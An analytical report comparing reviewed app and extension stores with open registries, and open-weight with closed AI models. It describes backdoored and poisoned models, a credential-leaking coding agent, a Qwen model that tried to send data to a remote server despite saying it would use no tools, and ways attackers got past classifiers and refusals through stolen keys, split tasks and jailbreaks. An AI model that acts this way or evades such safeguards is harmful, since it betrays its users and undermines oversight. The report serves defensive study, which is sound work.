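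The same study describes how one repackaged app moved between stores. The app appeared in Oppo's store in August 2019 and reached three of the monitored phones, then in Vivo's, where it reached two. In September it got into Google Play, where it stayed for nearly five months and reached 215. The researchers found about 3,500 harmful apps that had moved between stores. Those that moved into Google Play infected 3,003 phones through it, compared with 964 through the stores they had come from.

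A store's reputation may also make its failures worse. Fakeapp is a family of malware that imitates banking and antivirus apps. Copies on Google Play made up about 7% of the family's active files but caused roughly a quarter of its infections. People kept those copies for 29 days on average, about twice as long as usual for the family, even though Norton's app had warned them. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini think people kept them because they trusted what they had downloaded from Google Play, which is plausible, but they did not ask the phones' owners.

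### The Chrome Web Store

Browser extensions resemble agent skills more than phone apps do, because they add functions to a program that already handles the user's private information. Google reviews extensions before it lists them in the Chrome Web Store.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) collected records of 26,014 problem extensions for *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 of these for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking other rules. The other 184 had known security flaws. Together the extensions had 346 million users, including 280 million for those containing malware. These totals count a person once for each extension installed, so the number of people was lower. The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update.

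These records also make it possible to compare malware's share of listings with its share of users, which nobody has been able to do properly for skills. The researchers had data on another 226,762 extensions with no known problems, which averaged about 11,000 users each. Malware accounted for about 4% of extensions and about 10% of their users. The user figure is rough, partly because the store reports the most popular extensions only as having "10,000,000+" users. But it suggests that a rate based on listings can seriously understate how often people come across malware, even in a reviewed store.

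User ratings did not help identify malicious extensions. More than half of these extensions had no ratings, and the rest scored almost the same as harmless ones.

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, asked whether Google learned from its earlier takedowns. They collected 366,617 extensions over four years and grouped those that behaved alike. If Google had taken down at least one extension in a group, they treated the whole group as infringing. Of the 100,957 extensions in these groups, Google had taken down 72%, developers had withdrawn 11%, and 17% were still available. The researchers classed 86% of the 100,957 as republished, meaning that they closely resembled an extension Google had already taken down.

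There are good reasons not to read this as 86% of malware getting past a reviewer who had already seen it:

- "Infringing" is an inference from similarity. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, the method judged 83% correctly.
- Some copies may have appeared before Google took down the original, so its reviewers had no earlier decision to learn from.
- In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions were new-tab pages, most of which show wallpaper of cars, celebrities or cartoons. Google had removed nearly all of these, often for being repetitive.

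The evidence of inconsistent enforcement is still strong. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical background code, and Google removed three of them, one each in January, February and March 2023. Moreno and colleagues found 6,156 publishers with several takedowns each, and 663 of them still had an infringing extension in the store, although Google knew which accounts these were. An identity check achieves little if the store does not act against known offenders, which is a reason to expect less of developer verification on Android.

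Google's reviewers caught malicious extensions that automated scanners would have missed. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and only about 1% had set off any of its antivirus engines. Google can also disable malicious extensions in browsers that already have them. On Android, Norton's app could only warn owners, who kept harmful apps for about 20 days on average.

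Together, the two studies show that a large company with years of experience still left malware available to millions of people for months. They don't show what Chrome would be like without review, since there is no unreviewed store of similar size to compare it with.

### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI's review of ChatGPT plugins had a weakness that Google's review of Chrome extensions does not have. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024) explains that the developer of a Chrome extension uploads all its code, but a plugin ran on its developer's own server. The developer could therefore change what the plugin did after OpenAI had approved it. However, a plugin could not run code on the user's computer.

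OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise with instructions, documents and tools. People made more than three million of them in the first two months. The GPT Store lists public GPTs, and OpenAI polices it with software, human reviewers and reports from users.

For *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the GPT Store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using 10,000 common English words as search terms. They collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model and human reviewers then identified 2,051 of them (0.27%) that broke OpenAI's rules.

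That is lower than most of the confirmed rates for ClawHub, but the figures can't be compared directly. The researchers counted a GPT only if its name, description or suggested questions broke the rules, because they could not read the instructions behind it. They would have missed any GPT that hid its purpose well. OpenAI's reviewers, who could presumably see the instructions, had missed violations that were visible in the listings.

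Most of the forbidden uses, such as illegal activity and hate speech, also concern harm users might do to others. One of the paper's examples is a GPT whose suggested questions are about avoiding tax. Some violations may not have endangered anyone. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), which examined 1,000 GPTs, cites a gambling adviser called "Slot Machine Scout" and an "Anti-Communist GPT" as examples of violations.

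Xinyue Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs, or 0.06%, that displayed web addresses that VirusTotal flagged as malicious, mostly for phishing or malware. Some posed as legitimate services such as new trading platforms. But this count covers only addresses that a security company already knew about.

The researchers reported 1,804 of the rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 of them were gone, the largest removal in their data. OpenAI could evidently remove GPTs quickly once outsiders had found them, though five builders put theirs back up.

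Ordinary users were unlikely to do that searching. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined about 6,200 medical GPTs and found that 91% had no ratings. One creator had published 690 of them. As with skills, publishing was so easy that a single account could produce a large share of a category.

### The new app and connector directories

The GPT Store's figures can't be used to judge how safe the newer directories are. OpenAI's apps and the connectors in Anthropic's directory are built on MCP servers rather than customised chatbots. They can read a user's email or change files in an online account, so one malicious listing could do more damage than most GPTs. A low rate of malicious listings would therefore be less reassuring, although staff may have far fewer listings to review.

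Reviewers can test a connector that runs on its developer's server, but they can't be sure it will behave the same way a week later, as Anthropic itself warns. This was also the main weakness of plugins. Users can add unlisted servers too, so they could follow instructions on a convincing web page and add one that was never reviewed.

To measure how well these directories work, researchers would need to test the same connectors repeatedly after approval. A single scan, like the one of the GPT Store, would miss a connector that became harmful after the scan.

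### Review or isolation?

Reviewed stores often also differ from open registries in how their extensions run. A store's extensions may run on a company's servers or in a sandbox, while an OpenClaw skill normally runs on the user's computer with all the agent's privileges. Any safety advantage could come from the review or from the isolation.

The Android data help to separate the effects of review and isolation. Ordinary apps from Google Play and from alternative markets run on the same phones under the same permission system, so isolation can't explain why Play's apps were less often unwanted. The gap, a factor of 2.4 per install or 5.3 per file, is a rough guide to what stronger review can add, although differences between the stores' customers may account for some of it.

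Isolation would have made the ClawHavoc attacks less dangerous in the GPT Store. One malicious skill sent OpenClaw's settings file, with the owner's access keys, to an outside address. A GPT can run code only in OpenAI's sandbox, which has no such file. An OpenClaw agent could also follow the instructions for installing the fake prerequisites itself, but a GPT would have to persuade its user to download the malware. The 446 GPTs with malicious addresses suggest that some attackers were trying something similar.

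Isolation would have blocked the first attack and slowed the second even if OpenAI had reviewed nothing. Since its reviewers overlooked GPTs that openly broke the rules, isolation probably did more than review to protect users' computers. This judgement is based on how the attacks work, because nobody has counted the victims in either ecosystem.

Isolation does less to protect information that users hand over, because OpenAI's sandbox can't protect data once it reaches another company's server. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 109 of 500 GPTs relied on outside services. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and found 44,102 separate pieces of information that the GPTs could send to such services, or about eight each.

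Isolation also doesn't protect the accounts that a user connects on purpose. An email connector must be able to read email wherever it runs, so a hostile message can reach the model through it. Chrome extensions have the same problem. Chrome isolates them from one another, but an extension with permission to read a web page can read whatever the user types there.

Isolation also doesn't depend on having a gatekeeper. OpenClaw can run skills in a sandbox, so someone who runs an unreviewed skill can rely on the isolation if the sandbox is well configured. Anthropic's closed model can run skills on a user's own computer through Claude Code, where someone who installs a reviewed skill relies almost entirely on the review.

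## What risks does someone take on by running an open-weight model?

Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model takes on work that a closed model's provider would normally do, such as defending the model against hostile text and securing the server it runs on. The most immediate dangers are probably malware in the download and weak resistance to prompt injection. Researchers have also shown that hidden backdoors take few resources to plant and are very hard to find, though they showed this in demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

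### Who supplies the safeguards?

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. The two companies argue that an AI system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, as well as on whether it is open. For example, an open-weight model that summarises documents on a computer with no internet connection may pose less risk to a company than a closed model with access to the company's email.

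Openness changes who has to provide the safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that closed models often come with filters and security monitoring from the provider, while open-weight models often arrive as files without these protections. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting service may get some of them, depending on what the host offers.

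NVIDIA and Microsoft both release open-weight models, so they have an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. But their guidance lists 30 types of risk, which makes that claim easier for others to check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, an independent benchmarking company now uses the list to compare open-weight and closed models.

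### Model files that run code

The file that holds a model's weights can also contain malicious code. Developers have often shared models as "pickles", a format that the programming language Python uses to save data. A pickle is a list of steps for rebuilding the data, and one of those steps can be a command to the computer. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore run an attacker's code before the model produces any output. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, recommends formats such as Safetensors, which hold only data. It also warns that attackers have hidden malware in model files, so users should not treat a repository's own scans as a guarantee of safety.

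A safe format for the weights doesn't protect users from malicious code in other files. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an imitation that soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name "Open-OSS". It copied OpenAI's description and included instructions to start the model by running a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that took screenshots and stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

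The ClawHavoc attackers had used much the same trick on ClawHub, hiding their malware behind a set-up step. The fake Privacy Filter also fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers behind it could therefore change the malware without touching the repository, and a new scan of the files there would have found no difference.

The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated that number to make the fake look trustworthy, so we can't use it to estimate how many people they harmed. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script. All seven seem to come from one campaign, so they don't show how common malicious files are across Hugging Face. The imitation's ranking does show that popularity is a poor guide to safety. The account name would have been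 a better guide, since the real model was in OpenAI's own account.

### Altered copies

People who run open-weight models often don't use the developer's original file. The largest models don't fit on most machines, so users look for compressed versions, often made by strangers. Five of the six additional repositories had names containing "GGUF", a format popular for running compressed models on home computers. The attackers presumably expected users to accept such a copy from an unfamiliar account.

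A modified copy of a model may be less safe than the original, even if whoever modified it meant no harm. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can weaken its built-in protections without affecting how well it performs its task. A company that tests only the model's performance would not notice that the protections had weakened.

### Hidden backdoors

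A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. The backdoor is in the weights, so converting the file to a safer format does not remove it.

The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, handed over the project's credentials when a trigger appeared in its input. Nobody had tampered with the agent, which gave the model access to the credentials because coding agents often need them.

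Backdoors can also cause damage much later, when people run code that the model wrote. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, trained a model to write insecure code. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably produced programs that would let an attacker run commands on the machines that used them. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. A software company that used such a model could pass the weakness on to its customers without anything unusual happening on its own computers.

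A backdoor's trigger can be a context that the model recognises from many small cues, rather than a particular word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher planted the same backdoor of this kind in five open-weight models, each with one small round of fine-tuning. Such triggers are harder to train, because the model may learn to respond to the wrong cue, but a defender has no fixed string to search for.

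An attacker may need to change very little of the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a feature of some newer models, a large table of learned values that the model looks up according to the words in its input. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, they left the table alone and changed only the 32.8 million parameters (0.019%) that control how the model uses what it finds there. They trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests:

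| Share of harmful requests the model carried out | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

This backdoor switched off the model's refusals, which mainly endangers third parties. However, Fogel and colleagues also trained a tiny model to choose among five tools. It picked the tool the attacker wanted 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An agent that behaved like this could harm its owner directly.

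In all these cases the victim would have to load an altered file, and Fogel and colleagues did not study how an attacker would get past a file integrity check. Customers of a closed model face less of this risk because an outsider would have to break into the provider to replace the weights. But the provider or one of its employees could plant a backdoor, and customers could not examine the weights. F5 Labs accepts that this concern applies to closed American models too, "at least in theory".

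### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Fogel and colleagues used a meaningless trigger made of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. Even a tester who knew this format would face 26³ × 10⁴ possible triggers, or about 176 million. Trying them all at one per second would take about five and a half years. The tester could still miss the right one, because it worked on only about half of the HarmBench requests. In practice, a tester would know neither the format nor what the backdoor was meant to do.

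Ordinary use would probably not reveal the backdoor either. One of the altered Qwen models answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

For this reason Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm, with a cryptographic signature, that they have the file the developer published before they test what the model does. They say that no amount of behavioral testing can confirm this. If a model has no signature, they advise companies to record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

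The check has to cover the whole model. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher, and it accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. If it had checked only the lookup table, it would have accepted both.

Provenance can't show that the original model was safe, because the developer's signature would be valid even if the model contained a backdoor. Users still have to decide whether to trust the developer, and most developers don't disclose their training data.

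These checks also take time that people may not feel they have. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that many organisations are adopting models too quickly to inspect them.

### What can inspection of the weights reveal?

Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model can detect a change to even one weight and see which part of the model it is in, but working out what the change does is much harder. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a coding model with a backdoor in its first layer. Its creator plotted the differences between a normal model and a backdoored one, and the result was impossible to interpret. Programmers can often work out what an unfamiliar program does from its compiled code, but they have no comparable method for a model's weights.

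Researchers can still look for signs of a backdoor without an original to compare. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research on a scanner for this purpose. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it works as follows:

1. It gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that an attacker trained them on, which may include the trigger.
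2. It picks out suspicious pieces of that text.
3. It tests how the model reacts to each piece. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.
4. It ranks the pieces by how likely they are to be triggers.

An approximate version of a trigger can also set off a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording. This makes the search far easier than trying 176 million strings.

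The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It would probably work poorly on a model that writes insecure code in many different ways, or on AISLE's trigger, which is a context rather than a piece of text. A clean result therefore makes a backdoor less likely but can't rule one out. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

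### Resistance to hostile instructions

Even a genuine model without a backdoor can follow malicious instructions planted in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. Published tests often don't separate this from jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to break its own rules. People who run a model only for themselves face little risk from jailbreaks, since they would be the ones doing it, but a lot from prompt injection, especially if the model controls an agent. A company that offers a chatbot to the public faces both risks.

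The clearest evidence on prompt injection comes from a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. It recorded how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates of 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

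The difference is even larger for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attempts would mean that about one attempt in six succeeded. The figure would be about one in 15 for Kimi and about one in 650 for Gemini. These are only rough equivalents, because real attackers learn from their failures.

Jailbreaking tests show much more overlap between open and closed models. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models, mostly with single prompts or with conversations that worked towards forbidden content over several turns. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports the results of a later Cisco study of 15 closed models. The attacks it describes, such as role-play and rewording a refused request, are closer to jailbreaks than to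 the prompt injection named in its title.

| Test | What it measures | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Successful prompt injection within 15 attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% |
| Cisco | Successful jailbreaks over several turns | 25.86% (Gemma 3 1B) to 92.78% (Mistral Large 2) | 7.89% to 88.30% |
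| F5 Labs | Resistance to both, where a higher score is better | GLM-5.2 46.58, Qwen3.5-397B 81.13 | Claude Sonnet 5 93.08 |

The worst closed model in Cisco's tests, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, did almost as badly as the worst open-weight one. Its rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when the testers turned on its reasoning mode, so settings can matter a great deal. Cisco tested the two groups in separate studies, which makes small differences between them unreliable.

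Closed models got the best scores in all three tests, but that doesn't mean publishing a model's weights makes it easier to trick. Cisco attributes much of the variation among open-weight models to their developers' priorities. Meta, for example, leaves much of the safety work to the companies that build on its models. A developer could train a model to resist attacks and then publish it. F5 Labs found a gap of almost 35 points between two open-weight models, and concluded that you can't tell how secure a model is from whether a provider hosts it.

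Openness gives attackers one lasting advantage. They can practise on an exact copy of the model as often as they like, without a provider noticing their failed attempts or banning their accounts. Anyone who runs a popular open-weight model unchanged should assume that attackers have already practised on it.

A single score can also mislead buyers. Three Qwen3.5 models scored 88 to 91 in a separate F5 Labs test of multi-step attacks on agents, which put them among the ten best, but they scored only 31 to 58 on the test in the table. Their general performance was poor, at 16% to 29%, so some may have resisted the multi-step attacks partly because they weren't capable enough to carry them out. Buyers would learn more by testing a model with the tools and permissions they plan to give it.

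### Servers left open to the internet

Someone who runs a model for more than one device or user usually puts it on a server, which accepts requests over a network. If the owner exposes that server to the internet without a password, strangers can use the hardware at the owner's expense. If the server also stores conversations or connects to tools, the strangers may be able to read private data or send commands to the tools.

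The exposed OpenClaw gateways show how easily owners make this mistake. An intruder can take less from a model server without an agent attached, but the server's owner can make the same configuration errors.

Someone who runs an open-weight model has to install security updates, check the logs and keep intruders out, all of which a closed provider does for its customers. F5 Labs calls this extra work a "Do-It-Yourself" tax. However, a closed provider's mistakes can affect far more people, because a break-in or outage there may reach all its customers at once. An organisation with good security staff may therefore be safer running the model on its own server, while a small company without security staff would probably be safer with a closed service.

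### What does the user get in return?

Privacy is one of the main reasons to run an open-weight model. Hospitals, law firms and defence contractors may have documents that they can't send to an AI company, whatever the company promises by contract. They can keep both the documents and the model on their own machines.

This protection depends on the network as well as the model, as an incident in October 2026 shows. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. It then tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

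Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Other researchers suggested a more innocent explanation, that Alibaba had trained the model on practice tasks that stored files on its cloud servers. The upload could be just as damaging to a user with confidential files whether or not it was deliberate.

IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the attempted uploads occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A company that watched 10,000 actions before adopting the model would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A service that handled ten million actions a week could see up to 100. Blocking the model's internet access stops such uploads whatever causes them, but an agent that has to browse the web needs that access.

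Users also gain control over when the model changes. The provider of a closed model can change it without warning or withdraw it. According to Silicon Sands Studio's *Tech extra the model you downloaded*, a US export-control order in June 2026 took two leading commercial models offline worldwide for 18 days, because nobody could check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that an organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws it or changes the terms.

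A model that never changes also keeps its weaknesses. When attackers find a new way to manipulate it, the owner has to notice the problem, then wait for a new version or build a defence. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend putting filters and access limits around the model, since owners can update these faster than the weights.

Users also benefit from outside scrutiny of open-weight models, even if they never examine a model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits these models with greater transparency and with letting many more people test them for weaknesses. In the dispute over Qwen, for example, critics said that some of Cohere's follow-up tests had steered the model towards Alibaba's addresses, and Cohere responded by publishing its records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Anyone with suitable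 hardware could then run the same test on the same weights. The provider of a closed model could have changed it before anyone else had a chance to check.

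## Does keeping a model closed keep its abilities from attackers?

Keeping a model closed is also meant to protect third parties, since the developer can refuse, monitor and ban people who want help with an attack. Determined attackers still get past these controls, and an open-weight model of similar ability usually appears within months. Closing a model therefore mostly delays attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

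### The gates a provider controls

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. All the other gates belong to the service around the model:

| Gate | On a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| Classifiers | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Hosting companies can run them, and people with their own copy can leave them out |
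| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns across many accounts | Each host sees only its own customers, and nobody sees private use |
| Bans | The provider can cut off a customer | The customer can use another host or a private copy |
| Repairs | The provider can fix a weakness for everyone at once | A safer new version leaves old copies unchanged |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Impossible |

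Refusal training is the only gate that remains when someone downloads a model's weights, and people can easily undo it. One common method is "abliteration", which stops a model from refusing requests of any kind. CBS News searched for that term on Hugging Face and found more than 8,000 models. Many must be modified copies of the same few originals, since *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

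Removing the safeguards that make a model refuse also exposes more dangerous ability in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which compared the biochemical and hacking abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after their safeguards were removed. These models are now old, but the finding suggests that removing the safeguards from a current model would expose considerably more dangerous ability than it did in these.

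An attacker may not even need to alter the model. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, it met occasional refusals and got past them by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A safeguard that still worked after a model's release would have to be built into the model itself. Some researchers are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from models or make safeguards resistant to tampering. Critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, though Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

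### How two models responded to dangerous tasks

A 2026 comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI shows the clearest advantage of closed models. SaferAI gave models offensive hacking tasks, and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's ability in these subjects was only a few months behind Claude's, so its failure to refuse mattered.

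The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

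GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise admitted bad intentions rather than dangerous work, and an attacker can leave out the admission. On sensitive biology questions, the model complied more often than the American models CAISI tested and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not remove any of the model's refusal training, so it treats all these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

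As with resistance to prompt injection, the contrast with Claude partly reflects the developers' priorities, but only the developer of a closed model can make its refusals last. Frequent refusals can also hinder legitimate work. Closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation into a break-in.

### Catching misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Five involved biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not say that anyone in these cases intended harm. The users were working scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, and their research could also lead to vaccines or medicines. The cases therefore show that worrying use happens, but they do not show that Anthropic stopped five attacks.

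In one case, Anthropic's safeguards worked much as intended. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models. They did not stop the research, but they limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

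Another case shows how quickly people can get around a block. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers then set it up to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test to confirm that none of those questions reached Claude.

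In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 helped a customer of an account reseller draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and a filter that reads only the text can't determine an expert's reason for asking about a new compound. Anthropic concludes that only programmes for vetted users can offer such abilities safely.

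The number of accounts a provider bans does not measure how much harm it prevents. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from unsupported countries, and one person can open many accounts.

### Jailbreaks and stolen keys

The safeguards on closed models vary greatly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards on four of these models. FAR.AI took known jailbreaks apart and automatically recombined the pieces. It counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

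- xAI's Grok 4.5 was the weakest. An attacker could find a universal jailbreak for hacking for about $24, and one that worked in every field for $58.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for less than $300.
- FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would. That is a strong result against careless attackers, but skilled attackers do not search at random. For some models, the expert-guided combinations produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random ones. FAR.AI also warns that its prices apply to someone who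 already has its tools.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends on the least protected model within reach, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. This is right as long as the least protected model is capable enough for the attack. Keeping weights private therefore achieves little unless the company also builds strong safeguards. FAR.AI says that other developers already defend against each weakness it found, so the companies with weak safeguards could have done much better.

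Many attackers got the help they wanted from Claude without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rewrote the malware until the products could not. In another case, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14.

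The activist used Claude for a month entirely through stolen access keys. A stolen key gets around identity checks and earlier bans because the requests appear to come from a customer in good standing. Thieves find these keys in published code and phone apps, or take them from companies they have already hacked.

Dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces also helps attackers. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing spyware, but did less well when the same user spread the work over several small tasks.

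Anthropic found no such attacks on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and attributes this partly to their stronger safeguards, though it may have missed some attackers. None of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new technique. Claude did work that would once have taken a team, and a single successful attacker could repeat that work against dozens of victims.

### Copying a model through fake accounts

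Attackers can also take a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese rivals of doing it covertly with Claude. In February 2026 it said that they had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them:

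| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days, July 2026 | No figure |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million in 17 days, June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 |

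At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Such heavy use helps a provider spot fake accounts, but when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000, the traffic soon moved to another group.

This matters for third parties because a model trained on Claude's answers gains some of Claude's abilities but none of its safeguards. Anthropic says its experiments show that such a model can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even if the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish open-weight models, so any abilities their models gain this way can end up in files that anyone can download.

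Z.ai's experience suggests that strong safeguards make a closed model's abilities harder to copy. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills. They gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. Z.ai gives a different account of GLM-5.3's skills in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), saying it trained the model by letting it practise in controlled environments.

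Both accounts could be true, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from copying. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and its evidence is in records outsiders can't see. If Anthropic is right, weak safeguards on one closed model also shorten the time before open-weight models catch up with other closed models.

### Attackers who use open-weight models

Nearly all of the detailed evidence about misuse comes from closed models, because their providers monitor how people use them. Suppose attackers use closed and open-weight models equally often, and investigators discover 30% of the misuse of closed models but only 1% of the misuse of open-weight models, which people can run privately. Then 30 of every 31 known cases would involve a closed model.

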